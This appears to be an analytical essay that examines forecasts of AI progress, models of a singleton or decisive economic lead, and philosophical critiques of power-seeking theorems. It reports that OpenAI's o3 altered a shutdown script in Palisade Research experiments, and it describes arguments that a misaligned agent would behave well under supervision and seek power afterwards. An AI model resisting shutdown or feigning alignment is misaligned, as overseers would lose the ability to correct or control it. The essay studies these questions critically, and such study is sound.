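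In their second-quarter update for 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and a colleague added two alternatives to the time horizon, the leading AI company's revenue and coding uplift. They prefer coding uplift, which is the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. Kokotajlo's central estimates are that uplift is now 2, that the excess over 1 doubles every five months, and that coding is fully automated when uplift reaches 20. The excess would then have to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. If uplift is now 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible value, reaching 20 would take about 44 months.

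Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date. The methods use different data, so their agreement is better evidence than agreement between two versions of one model. But the same person guessed what level of revenue, uplift or time horizon would correspond to automated coding, and the methods share the rest of the AI Futures Model. The forecasters acknowledge that they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views. Lifland had also looked at the results of the simple uplift calculation before setting his uplift parameters.

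Overall, the new forecasts are slightly earlier than the previous ones. The earlier model let software improvements take effect without any time for training a new AI system, a structural omission that Ord's work on generation times would lead one to look for. The update includes that time, which makes the fastest scenarios after automated coding less likely.

### Coalitions that never renegotiate

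Langley considers cooperation the strongest objection to a singleton, and tested it with three rules. Under the first, agents do not cooperate. Under the second, all agents except the leader pool their resources against it. Under the third, they pool but leave the coalition when they would benefit from leaving. A singleton formed in all 50 trials of each rule, and the average time to a tenfold lead was 10.09 units under all three.

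If cooperation suppressed one leader after another, as *Godlike Causal Eventuality* describes, it would be odd for the average time to stay the same to two decimal places. An example in the same post suggests an explanation. A coalition of eight agents gets 88 per cent of the resources, or 11 per cent per member, while the only outsider gets 12 per cent and crosses the threshold first.

These are the shares that Langley's rule gives when α = 1, the outsider has a capability of 1.1 and each member has 1. The coalition fails in this setting because the nine agents would get the same shares without it. When α = 1, an agent's share is its capability divided by the total capability of all agents, and pooling doesn't change that total.

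With α = 2, the combined capability of 8 counts as 64 and the outsider's 1.1 counts as 1.21. Each member now gets 12.3 per cent and the outsider 1.9 per cent, so the outsider falls behind. With α = 0.5, pooling hurts the members, who get 9 per cent each while the outsider gets 27. Testing a range of α values would therefore have been informative.

The other crucial assumption is structural. The members divide their resources among themselves and never renegotiate, even as the outsider approaches the threshold. If they could renegotiate, they might give the whole 88 per cent to one member. With those shares held fixed, β at 0.5 and the threshold at 3, that member would cross in about 1.7 time units and the outsider in about 11. That member might then dominate its former partners, so renegotiation doesn't rule out a singleton. An agreement made beforehand might bind that member, but the model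 cannot represent one.

### Two competing economies

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, asks when a temporary lead in AI becomes a lasting economic one. The model follows two economies, a leader and a follower. Let x be the gap in the quality of their AI technology and z the gap in how widely they use it, both measured as logarithms of ratios. After the initial advantage has faded, and if hardware is plentiful and investment adjusts quickly,

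dx/dt = λx·x + b·z

dz/dt = ρ·x + λz·z

If λx is negative, knowledge spreads and the follower catches up, and if it is positive, better AI speeds up its own improvement. The coefficient b measures how much an economy learns from using AI, and ρ measures how strongly improvements in AI encourage wider use.

The lead fades if λx + λz is negative and λx·λz is larger than b·ρ. Suppose λx and λz are both −0.2, so their product is 0.04. If b and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01, and the gaps eventually shrink by about 10 per cent a year. If b and ρ are both 0.9, their product is 0.81, and the gaps double about once a year, even though each gap would close on its own. A lead can therefore last without an intelligence explosion, but it can also disappear, whereas in Langley's model with a shared threshold and no shocks, the leader always wins.

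Sytsma also covers scarce hardware and slow investment. Scarce hardware limits how widely the leader can use its AI, but the leader can spend its extra income on more hardware and so keep the follower behind. When hardware is plentiful, slow investment delays divergence but doesn't prevent it.

In 4,000 runs with randomly drawn parameters, about 21 per cent of the leads faded, and about half grew into a hundredfold income gap within 20 years. These percentages depend heavily on the range for λx, which is drawn uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50. About 62 per cent of runs therefore have a positive λx, which guarantees divergence in this model. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 had a positive λx. About 78 per cent of the runs with a positive λx reached that gap, compared with about 5 per cent of those with a negative one.

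The upper limit of 0.50 rests partly on guesses. Sytsma assumes that half of all software progress affects the quality of AI in the model's sense, and that a quarter of the leader's speed-up survives imitation by the follower. If only a tenth of the speed-up survived, the same calculation would give an upper limit of about 0.2, and 40 per cent of runs would have a positive λx. Sytsma presents the runs as an exploration of what could happen, not a forecast, and the percentages are best read that way.

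Sytsma also changed the parameters of several example scenarios by 20 per cent in each direction, and the type of outcome stayed the same in at least 80 of 81 runs for each scenario. However, a 20 per cent change can't turn a λx of 0.1 negative. The sign of λx also matters for policy. Sytsma simulated a strong package of restrictions on the leader's technology and hardware, starting when the leader's income reached five times the follower's. The package prevented a hundredfold gap within 20 years in 93 per cent of the runs with a negative λx that would otherwise have reached one, and in 12 per cent of such runs with a positive λx.

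The equations cannot hold for very large gaps. With λx at 0.5 and no other effects, a 10 per cent lead in technology would grow in 20 years to a ratio with more than 900 digits. Sytsma notes that if catching up got easier as the gap widened, the lead would level off at a large but finite size instead of growing without limit. If λx starts at 0.5 and falls by 0.1 for each unit that x rises, the ratio levels off at about 148. This would not be a singleton in Langley's sense, but the leader's technology would still be 100 times as good as the follower's after about 13 years.

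## Whether a theorem's terms describe real AI systems

A theorem can be correct and still fail to support the conclusion people draw from it, because its terms may mean less in the mathematics than in ordinary speech. The best-known example in AI safety is the word "power". In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019; final version accepted at NeurIPS 2021), Turner, Smith and colleagues proved that in many simple environments, most goals make it best for an agent to keep its options open and avoid shutdown. Several later theorems build on the paper, and people cite it when arguing that advanced AI would try to take control from humans.

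### States, rewards and power

The paper uses Markov decision processes to model an agent making a sequence of choices. Each process has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state based only on the current state and action. A reward function R assigns a number to each state, and the agent receives that number on every visit. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, so a reward of 1 arriving k steps from now is worth γ^k. A policy specifies what the agent does in each state, and an optimal policy earns the highest possible total discounted reward.

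Write V_R(s, γ) for that highest total when the agent starts in state s. Turner and colleagues define the power of the state as

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V_R(s, γ) − R(s)]

where E is an average over a range of possible reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the starting state, which the agent can't influence, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. Power in this sense is the ability to achieve a range of goals.

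Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down stays in one state forever, so its power is 1/2, the average reward. An agent that can choose between two states and stay there takes the better one, so its power is 2/3. With three states, its power is 3/4. This definition of power does not involve money, weapons or other people, and an agent alone in its universe can have a lot of it.

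### Counting reward functions

There are infinitely many reward functions, so the phrase "most reward functions" needs a definition. Turner and colleagues take one reward function and shuffle its numbers among the states in every possible way, which gives a family of functions called an orbit. They say that most reward functions favour action a over action a′ if, in every orbit, at least as many members favour a as favour a′.

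Comparing options also needs a definition. Let F(s) be the set of futures available from s, where each future records how often the agent visits each state under some policy. F(s) contains a copy of F(s′) if swapping the labels of certain pairs of states turns every future in F(s′) into one in F(s). Two results follow, in which ≥most means "at least as large, for most reward functions":

- A state that offers more options tends to give the agent more power: POWER(s, γ) ≥most POWER(s′, γ) whenever F(s) contains a copy of F(s′).
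- Keeping options open tends to be optimal. Let P(s, a, γ) be the probability that action a is optimal in state s. If the futures after a contain a copy of the futures after a′, and the agent can reach the states involved only by choosing a or a′ in s, then P(s, a, γ) ≥most P(s, a′, γ).

Both proofs rely on swapping labels. Whenever a reward function favours the smaller set of futures, swapping the labels turns it into one that favours the larger set. No two functions turn into the same one, so at least as many reward functions favour the larger set as favour the smaller.

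Suppose an agent must choose one of four states, one of which is shutdown, and stay there forever. The states have rewards of 4, 3, 2 and 1 in some order. Shutdown gets the 4 in six of the 24 possible orders, so it is best for 1 in 4 reward functions. Independent random rewards give the same answer. With 99 alternatives, shutdown would be best for 1 in 100.

The paper's main theorem extends this kind of count to agents that maximise their average reward over the very long run. A corollary is that such agents tend not to end up in any given state. This applies equally to shutdown and to a particular spot in the middle of a room. A robot can cross the middle of the room on its way elsewhere, but it can't leave shutdown, so it has to avoid shutdown altogether to end up anywhere else.

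### A correction about meaning

More power does not always make an option better. Alexander Turner had to correct an early interpretation of the work on this point. In *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, Turner (posting as TurnTrout, 2019) imagines a student choosing between college, which leads to either of two careers, and trade school, which leads to a third. The student can still go to college after trade school.

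Trade school keeps all three careers open, so for a patient student with random preferences its power is 3/4, compared with 2/3 for college. But the third career is best for only a third of possible preferences. For the other two thirds, going straight to college is better, because trade school would be a detour. An appendix to the 2021 paper proves that greater power does not imply a greater chance of being optimal, using an abstract environment that gives the same numbers.

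Rohin Shah, who later co-authored the paper, and Vanessa Kosoy had pointed out the problem. Turner knew of no error in the proofs, but concluded that the theorem "wasn't as suggestive as I thought".

### Where the theorem stops

In the discussion at the end of the paper, Turner and colleagues go beyond their theorems and conjecture that, when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". The theorems have no separate quantity for resources and don't cover effects on other agents. In the basic examples, shutdown is an action the agent can take, and no one else is present who could shut it down. Turner and colleagues also suggest that agents would generally stop people from deactivating them, but showing this would require a model of those people and what they can do.

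The authors label the claim about resources as a conjecture, as Jaffe and Quinn's rules for speculative mathematics would require. They add that the results do not prove that superintelligent AI will seek power, and that they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking policies disempower other agents. Someone who cites the paper as proof that AI will take over therefore claims more than its authors did.

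An older model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares (2015) does include resources. It divides the universe into regions, and a superintelligent agent moves resources between them to maximise the total value it sees in them. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad explains that this agent will not mind draining a region it is indifferent to, and will prefer to drain a region if it can gain more value by using the resources elsewhere. What happens to people then depends on how much the agent values the region they live in, which the model takes as given.

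### Does avoiding shutdown lead to catastrophe?

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, published in June 2026, Thorstad gives a fuller criticism of Turner and colleagues' argument. The paper begins with instrumental convergence, the idea that some means are useful for almost any end. The fact that power would help with many goals does not show that many agents would pursue it. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad also values fairness and other people's welfare, and would not rob a bank even if sure of getting away with it. The argument for existential risk needs an even stronger claim, which Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. It states that a wide range of agents would pursue something like power so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

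Thorstad's first objection, premise shifting, is that the theorems support a different claim, one about shutdown. An agent can avoid shutdown for an hour to finish a calculation without wanting to rule anyone. It can also seek power in the paper's sense to save whales or benefit humanity. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about degree. A state may seek power without wanting to obliterate its competitors, since it may place some value on their people.

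This objection succeeds against anyone who treats the theorems as a proof of Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. The theorems still have a smaller role, which Thorstad accepts. People often respond to warnings about AI by saying that they could switch off a dangerous system, and a result about shutdown is relevant to that response. But the result supports the argument for catastrophe only if there is separate evidence that the system would be dangerous.

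### Dreamland

Thorstad's second objection is that a simple redesign appears to reverse the result. The redesign replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a network of states that the agent can move between but never leave, and in each of which it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has ten states and there are still three alternatives, the best of the 13 states is in Dreamland for 10 in 13 random reward functions.

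| How the modeller describes the choice | Share favouring shutdown or Dreamland |
|---|---|
| Shutdown, or a single state for everything else | 1 in 2 |
| Shutdown, or three other states | 1 in 4 |
| Ten Dreamland states, or three other states | 10 in 13 |
| The same, plus ten outside states for the same harmless activities | 10 in 23 |

Thorstad argues that defenders of the theorem face a dilemma. If they accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, designers have an easy fix and the threat is not durable. If they reply that a sophisticated agent would see the ten states as nearly the same, they give up the counting method that made shutdown look unlikely.

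The easy fix is unconvincing because an agent can also count sheep outside Dreamland. Adding those outside states makes Dreamland the minority choice again, as the last row shows, and the real world has far more than three alternatives.

The other half of the dilemma is a more serious problem. If all ten Dreamland states must have the same reward, the share returns to 1 in 4. But if the agent also regards the three alternatives as much the same, the share is 1 in 2. The modeller can't choose between these answers without knowing which differences the agent cares about. That is part of the agent's goal, which the theorem was supposed to work without knowing. The theorem's inequality remains true under each description, but the shares can't be used as probabilities for a real machine.

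### From possible goals to trained agents

Thorstad's remaining objection is that counting shuffled goals does not predict what an agent will do. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these numbers would produce a robber. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, three quarters of the possible shuffles favour a crime, up from half. But the person is no more likely to commit one, because their values came from upbringing and moral learning, not from shuffling.

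The same reasoning applies to AI training. Suppose that, with probability p, training gives an agent the goal its designers intended, under which it accepts shutdown, and otherwise gives it a random goal. In the four-state example, the agent avoids shutdown with probability (1 − p) × 3/4, which is about 68 per cent if p is 0.1 and 0.75 per cent if p is 0.99. The theorem gives the 3/4 but does not determine p. If p is 0.99, even a million alternatives to shutdown would raise the probability only to about 1 per cent.

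Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They note that some members of an orbit may be more likely in practice than others. They also note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that this may be hard.

Thorstad also argues that p could be high for systems built on language models. When asked to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, GPT-4o refused to give everyone tumours for research and explained why that would be wrong. This is good evidence that the model understood the instruction, but weaker evidence of what a more capable system would do when acting on its own for weeks.

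### Randomly chosen desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow applies standard decision theory to an agent with randomly selected desires. Gallow finds that the agent is biased towards leaving less to chance, keeping its present desires and having more choices later, but does not find a general bias towards power.

The four-state example shows how the first of these biases can work. Suppose shutdown leads at random to one of many outcomes, each with a random reward between 0 and 1. The agent's expected reward from shutdown is close to 1/2. Shutdown is best only if all three alternatives are worth less than that, which happens 1 time in 8 instead of 1 in 4. Shutdown is less attractive under this description because the agent gives up control over what happens next.

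Even so, these biases may not lead to conflict with humans. Thorstad reports Gallow's argument that disempowering people could reduce the agent's options by leaving it fewer others to interact with. The biases can also favor opposite choices, and Gallow admitted in an online reply to a reader to having no idea which would outweigh the other in a particular decision.

Gallow's method shares a weakness with the theorems. It assumes that how much the agent likes one possible world is independent of how much it likes another, even if the two are nearly identical. Gallow chose this distribution as the most natural reading of the claim about random desires, and asked critics to propose a better one. The request is fair, because anyone who says that most goals favour power needs a distribution over goals.

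The bias towards keeping present desires is also disputed. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, accepted by *Philosophical Studies* in 2025, argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

### Agents that are not optimal

Real AI systems rarely find optimal policies, so a natural defence is to show that the results do not depend on optimality. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a property called retargetability. A decision-maker is retargetable from A to B if a certain change to its settings makes it choose B whenever it would have chosen A. If each setting that leads to A can be changed in n such ways, and the resulting settings are all different, then at least n times as many settings lead to B as to A.

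Suppose a Pac-Man player can either be killed by a ghost or survive and reach one of two endings, a cherry or an apple. If the player's settings value death at 10, the cherry at 5 and the apple at 0, swapping the 10 with either of the other numbers makes survival best. At least twice as many settings therefore favour survival as favour death. The same kind of argument covers some players that choose badly or at random, but not one that heads for the ghost whatever its settings are.

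A learning algorithm's retargetability depends on its ability. In the adventure game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the early algorithm DQN could not get out of the first room, so changing the rewards outside that room did not affect its behavior. An algorithm that explores well can learn to collect whichever item the designer rewards. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms will generally be more retargetable, and that advanced ones will produce agents that seek power under most reward settings.

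Turner and Tadepalli's result answers the objection about optimality but still relies on counting settings. A useful assistant is highly retargetable, since it can write a poem or book a flight depending on what the user asks for, but users don't come up with requests by shuffling the values of all possible outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli list cases where their result is not worrying or does not apply, including AI that shares human interests and AI that is retargetable only in its immediate actions.

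Turner has separately argued that training does not necessarily make an agent pursue reward. Reward changes the agent's network during training, and the resulting agent may pursue something else or have no single goal. Turner later wrote in an online discussion that thinking about optimal policies at all had been misguided, and that ignoring a critic who said so had made the work much less useful. Turner still thought the theorems were interesting as statements about goals an agent might represent internally when it plans.

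### Goals that fit the training data

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) account for training by considering every reward function under which the agent's behaviour in training would have been optimal. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" were both consistent with the agent's behaviour in training. When testers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

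Krakovna and Kramar assume that training picks one of the compatible goals at random. They put the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or move among states that it never visited in training. If the agent can keep returning to n of those states, and it values the future enough, it avoids shutdown under at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals. For n = 99, that is at least 99 per cent of them.

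This partly answers Thorstad, since the count now leaves out goals that training has excluded. But the result assumes that training does not constrain the value of unvisited states. Neural networks are useful because they apply what they have learned to similar cases. The CoinRun experiment shows that they can carry over the wrong goal, but the agent learned a simple goal close to the intended one. An agent that assigned random values to new states might have run into a wall. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence that several goals can fit the training data than that training chooses among them at random.

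The paper also assumes that rewards are never negative, which matters more than it might seem to. In Krakovna and Kramar's model, an agent that shuts down collects one last reward and then nothing. In Turner and colleagues' model, it collects the reward for the shutdown state forever. The table compares the two with three alternatives to shutdown, a discount rate of 0.9 and independent random rewards:

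| Range of rewards | Shutdown is best if it pays forever | Shutdown is best if it pays once |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 25 per cent | 0.025 per cent |
| −1 to 1 | 25 per cent | about 13 per cent |
| −1 to 0 | 25 per cent | about 86 per cent |

If every remaining state has a negative reward, most agents prefer to stop. This is realistic, because developers often give agents a small penalty for each step to make them finish quickly. Krakovna and Kramar list the sign of the rewards among the assumptions they would like others to relax.

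*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives an account of training that does not rely on random choice. It argues that an agent with a misaligned goal would behave well while it expected supervisors to penalise bad behaviour. The high rewards it earned would then reinforce that goal, and after training it would seek power more openly. This is the sort of mechanism Thorstad asks for, but the argument is informal, and it assumes an agent that already has a misaligned goal and understands its situation.

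Experiments on trained models can test such claims more directly. In 2025 the non-profit Palisade Research gave language models maths problems and warned them that a script would shut down the computer before they finished. OpenAI's o3 sometimes altered the script even when told to allow the shutdown, and did so far more often without that instruction. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that this behaviour disappeared when they made clear that shutdown took priority over finishing the problems.

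The experiments show that a trained system can resist shutdown without anyone asking it to. They are weaker evidence for the theorems, because a count over reward functions does not predict that the wording of an instruction would matter as much as it did. A simpler explanation is that training had rewarded these models for finishing tasks, and a shutdown would have prevented them from finishing this one.

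### A partial defence

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) answers Gallow and Thorstad with a more general theory. It drops the discounted rewards. Its agents face a finite tree of choices and chance events, and they care only about the final outcome. Their goals are random, meaning that no outcome is more likely than another to receive a given value. Tarsney shows that power, under several definitions, is useful for most goals, though to different degrees.

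Tarsney also proves that neither power nor any other convergent goal can rank all the options an agent might face. Suppose one option gives outcome C for certain, while another tosses a fair coin between A and B. An agent that likes C most takes the certain option, and one that likes C least takes the coin toss. For an agent that ranks C between A and B, the choice depends on how far C's value is from each of theirs. Two thirds of agents toss the coin if agents typically value one outcome far above the other two, but two thirds take C if they typically value one outcome far below the other two. Predicting which option most agents would choose therefore requires knowing more about their goals.

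The theory predicts more when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. With that power, the agent could bring about the outcome it liked best, so almost every goal would favour taking the chance. The result is therefore most relevant to scenarios with a potential singleton, such as Langley's. It does not show that any AI will get such a chance. In Langley's model, that depends on the decisive premise about the threshold. Tarsney defends only one premise of the argument for catastrophe and is unsure how much weight the whole argument deserves, partly because it is unclear how hard alignment will be.

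### What a model of extinction would have to contain

The power-seeking theorems leave out most of what happens between an agent's choice and a catastrophe. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) ask what a model would need to include to test the whole argument that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. They take no position on whether that claim is true.

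They explain their method with the example of a rocket. Alice points it straight at the Moon, and Bob says it will miss because the Moon will have moved before it arrives. A model that tests Bob's argument may be inaccurate in many ways, but it must include the rocket's direction, the Moon's motion, the travel time and the Moon's diameter. The diameter matters because the Moon takes nearly an hour to move by its own width, so a rocket aimed at its centre would still hit if it arrived within about 25 minutes.

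Kovarik and colleagues apply the same method to an argument for extinction and derive these conditions:

- The things people care about, such as being alive or happy, must not be basic elements of the model. A game with buttons marked "help" and "harm" leaves out the difficulty of specifying what people want.
- The agent must be able to alter or dismantle almost anything in its environment.
- Some outcomes must represent human extinction.
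- The agent must have some way around restrictions. The model can provide this through other agents that respond flexibly, through copies of the agent, through restrictions that are themselves part of the environment, or through effects that the designer did not know about.

They add that someone must have built or chosen the model to describe the phenomenon reasonably accurately. Chess, for example, is a poor model of a medieval war. For rigorous theory, experts must also be able to find nearly optimal strategies and prove them nearly optimal.

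The four-state example easily passes this last test, but it fails all four conditions in the list because shutdown is a basic element, there is nothing to dismantle, no humans exist, and nobody tries to restrict the agent. The real world meets every condition derived from the argument, but no one can solve it mathematically.

Kovarik and colleagues worry that every model detailed enough to be informative will be too complex to analyse. Experiments might not help either, because a realistic one could require building the dangerous system. Extinction risk from AI might then be real but undetectable with current scientific methods.

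They offer this only as a possibility. Each of their conditions seems to make a model more complex, but they do not prove that a model meeting all of them would be impossible to solve. They also suggest breaking the argument into parts and studying each with a simpler model. Turner and colleagues' theorems would then be relevant to the claim that many goals give an agent a reason to avoid shutdown, though they could not test the whole argument. The difficulty would then be showing that the parts fit together. For instance, a goal that training is likely to produce might not be one that makes disempowering humans worthwhile.

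### Credible worlds and adequate tools

Philosophers disagree about how people can learn about the world from a model that leaves so much out. In *Credible Worlds* (2000), the economist Robert Sugden argued that a theoretical model describes an imaginary world, which need not be a stripped-down copy of the real one. Readers reason from the imaginary world to the real one by induction, much as they might reason from several known cities to another. In Sugden's view, this is justified if the model is credible, meaning that it describes how things could be, as a realistic novel does. One of his main examples is Schelling's segregation model, which describes imaginary cities whose residents behave in a recognisable way.

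On this account, some parts of the power-seeking literature deserve more trust than others. An agent that avoids shutdown to finish a task is plausible, and o3's behaviour makes it more so. A population of agents whose values come from shuffling numbers among states is much less credible, because no developer trains AI that way. A reader could accept that the mechanism might operate in real systems while giving no weight to the fractions calculated over such a population.

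The philosopher of science Wendy Parker argues in *Model Evaluation: An Adequacy-for-Purpose View* (2020) that modellers should ask whether a model is good enough for a particular use, given who is using it, how and in what circumstances. A model that is adequate for one purpose can be useless for another, and it need not resemble its target in general.

Turner and colleagues wrote partly in response to the suggestion that fears of power-seeking come from projecting human traits onto machines. Their model is adequate for answering that suggestion, since its agents have no human instincts and most still avoid shutdown. It also justifies warning designers not to assume that an agent will be indifferent to its off switch. But it is not enough to estimate how likely a particular AI system is to resist shutdown, let alone how likely AI is to disempower humanity.

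Dreamland is not very credible as a world in Sugden's sense, because nobody is likely to build a machine with ten inescapable states for counting sheep. It does better on Parker's account, which judges a model by whether it suits its purpose. Thorstad uses Dreamland to show that the count depends on how the modeller divides up the states, and an unrealistic example can show this as well as a realistic one.

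## Fitting a model to data and projecting it far ahead

Most projections of the distant future have dates too far off for anyone to check, but one famous example came due in November 2026. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, a short article in *Science*, fitted an equation to 24 estimates of the world's population, running from the time of Christ to the 1950s:

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

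N is the number of people and t is the year. The population estimates typically lay within about 7 per cent of the curve. When t reaches 2026.87, the denominator is zero and N is infinite. This corresponds to 13 November 2026, and the article gives a margin of 5.5 years either way.

The curve solves dN/dt = a·N^(1 + 1/k), where a is a constant and k is 0.99. This is Langley's growth equation again, with β at about −1.01. Von Foerster and colleagues expected growth to speed up as numbers rose because people can communicate and form coalitions, so a larger population might develop better technology, which would let it grow faster. Animals in a crowded environment compete for food, so their growth slows as their numbers rise.

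### How the projection fared

The table compares the equation with the United Nations' population figures, in billions:

| Year | Equation | UN | Equation's growth over the decade | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | | |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 17% | 22% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 21% | 20% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 27% | 20% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 37% | 16% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 59% | 14% |
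| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 143% | 12% |

For forty years the equation's projections were never more than about 12 per cent out, and for most of that time they were too low. They were more accurate in 1990 than in 1970, so someone who checked only the totals might have become more confident in the equation just before it failed.

The equation's failure is visible earlier in the growth columns than in the totals. The equation requires percentage growth to rise every decade, but actual growth had stopped rising by the 1970s, and in the 1980s it was 20 per cent instead of the 27 per cent the equation implied. The failure took longer to show in the totals because the population was above the curve at the start of the 1980s. A projection that ends in a singularity depends on the growth rate, so the growth rate is the first thing to check.

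The birth rate fell from about five children per woman in the early 1960s to about 2.3 by 2020. Von Foerster and colleagues knew that such a fall could stop the explosion, and they called for a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would bring families down to just over two children. They expected it to be extraordinarily difficult to set up, but birth rates fell in most countries without one.

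### What the error bar left out

The margin of 5.5 years measures how far the date could shift because the population estimates are scattered around the curve. To calculate it, von Foerster and colleagues had to assume that the curve had the right form, so the margin does not allow for other kinds of growth. Even with the date at the late end of the margin and the other two fitted numbers unchanged, the curve gives 14.8 billion people for 2020.

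They also argued that the extrapolation went "only 4 percent" beyond the last observation. That is true in years, but the population on their curve doubled fewer than five times between the time of Christ and 1958, and it would have to double infinitely many times in the remaining 69 years.

Their other argument was a kind of backtest. With the equation and the population figures of the day, Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The errors shrink partly because the date was getting closer. As a share of the time remaining, they fall only from about a quarter to about a seventh. All three rulers lived while growth was speeding up, so none of these tests could have shown what would happen if the acceleration stopped.

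Extrapolated backwards, the equation puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, roughly eight times the age that astronomers then gave the universe. Von Foerster and colleagues replied that the assumption about communication loses its meaning so far in the past, but they did not consider that it might also do so in the future.

Yakovenko (2025) revisited the question in *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, using data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. Population at first grew exponentially, by a factor of about 2.7 every 3,000 years, and then gradually faster. It did not follow a curve like the one from 1960, with a singularity in 2030, until about 1700. Yakovenko links the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. The 1960 equation had seemed to describe two thousand years of growth, but the pattern it described lasted only about three centuries.

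In the 21st century the data leave that curve too. Yakovenko replaces C/(2030 − t) with a formula that has a peak in 2030 instead of a singularity:

N = C / √((2030 − t)² + 32²)

In 1960, the formula without a singularity would have fitted the data nearly as well as the one with it. With the same C, the two differ by 3 per cent in 1900 and by 9 per cent in 1960, which is not much more than the scatter in the 1960 article. For 2020, however, the formula with the singularity gives more than three times as many people as the other.

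The new formula is itself an extrapolation. The UN's 2024 projections, which track births and deaths by age and country, put the peak in the 2080s. A modeller can also keep the singularity by postponing it, but one who does this whenever the data don't fit is no longer testing the equation. *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page that lets readers adjust the 1960 equation, suggests that a doomsday around 2100 and an exponent of 1.17 also fit reasonably well.

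### Looking for acceleration in AI

Langley's preprint looks for signs of the decisive premise in data on AI. It fits quadratic curves, y = a + bt + ct², to the computing power used in training and to scores on five benchmarks. If y is the logarithm of capability, a straight line (c = 0) corresponds to exponential growth, or β = 0, and an upward bend (c > 0) corresponds to a negative β. None of the six series bent upwards by a statistically significant amount. The series for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, decelerated strongly (c = −0.651).

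Langley deserves credit for reporting a result that doesn't support the preprint's own premise. But in the model, β equals 0.5 while an agent is below the threshold T, so its growth should slow until it crosses T. The lack of a clear upward bend is therefore only weak evidence against A4 unless someone can say where T is, though a bend would have supported A4.

Within months, by September 2026, FrontierMath scores had reached 94 per cent, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) then estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's team spent 11 weeks studying internal performance data, computing budgets, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewing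 about 15 employees.

The factor of two is uncertain. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and that it drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. A factor of 1.1 would leave hardly anything to explain. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't repeat the analysis.

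Even a true doubling of the pace would not establish a negative β. If a company's models used to double in capability every eight months and now do so every four, their capability is growing along a steeper exponential curve, which never reaches infinity. A4 requires the pace to keep rising as capability rises. METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. This estimate is more relevant to A4 than the factor of two, because A4 depends on this kind of feedback. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

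Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, though he allows that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear. "Naive" is the right word because the assessment compares only two periods, which give a single change of pace. Predicting the next change requires assuming how the feedback behaves at higher levels of capability, where nobody has measured it.

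### Ceilings and short series

The fits missed an acceleration that METR could see soon afterwards, partly because METR had later data, including some of Anthropic's internal results for unreleased models. Quadratic fits to benchmark scores are also a weak way to detect acceleration.

A benchmark score can't exceed 100 per cent, so gains shrink near the top even when ability is growing faster. Suppose an AI's ability, measured as the log-odds of solving a typical problem, rises by 1.0, then 1.2, then 1.4, then 1.6. Starting from 50 per cent, its score goes to 73, 90, 97 and 99.5, and the gains fall from 23 points to 2. Near the bottom of the scale the distortion is reversed. Equal steps of 1 take the score from 2 per cent to 5, 12 and 27, so steady progress looks like sharp acceleration.

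The ceiling doesn't explain why FrontierMath scores slowed while they were still below 50 per cent. A sudden jump may explain it better. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the best score was 2 per cent in late 2024, 24 per cent once OpenAI announced its o3 model that December, and 40.7 per cent at the end of 2025. Progress slowed sharply, from 22 points in a few weeks to 17 in a year. A parabola through those three scores turns downwards and is below zero by September 2026, when the real score was 94 per cent.

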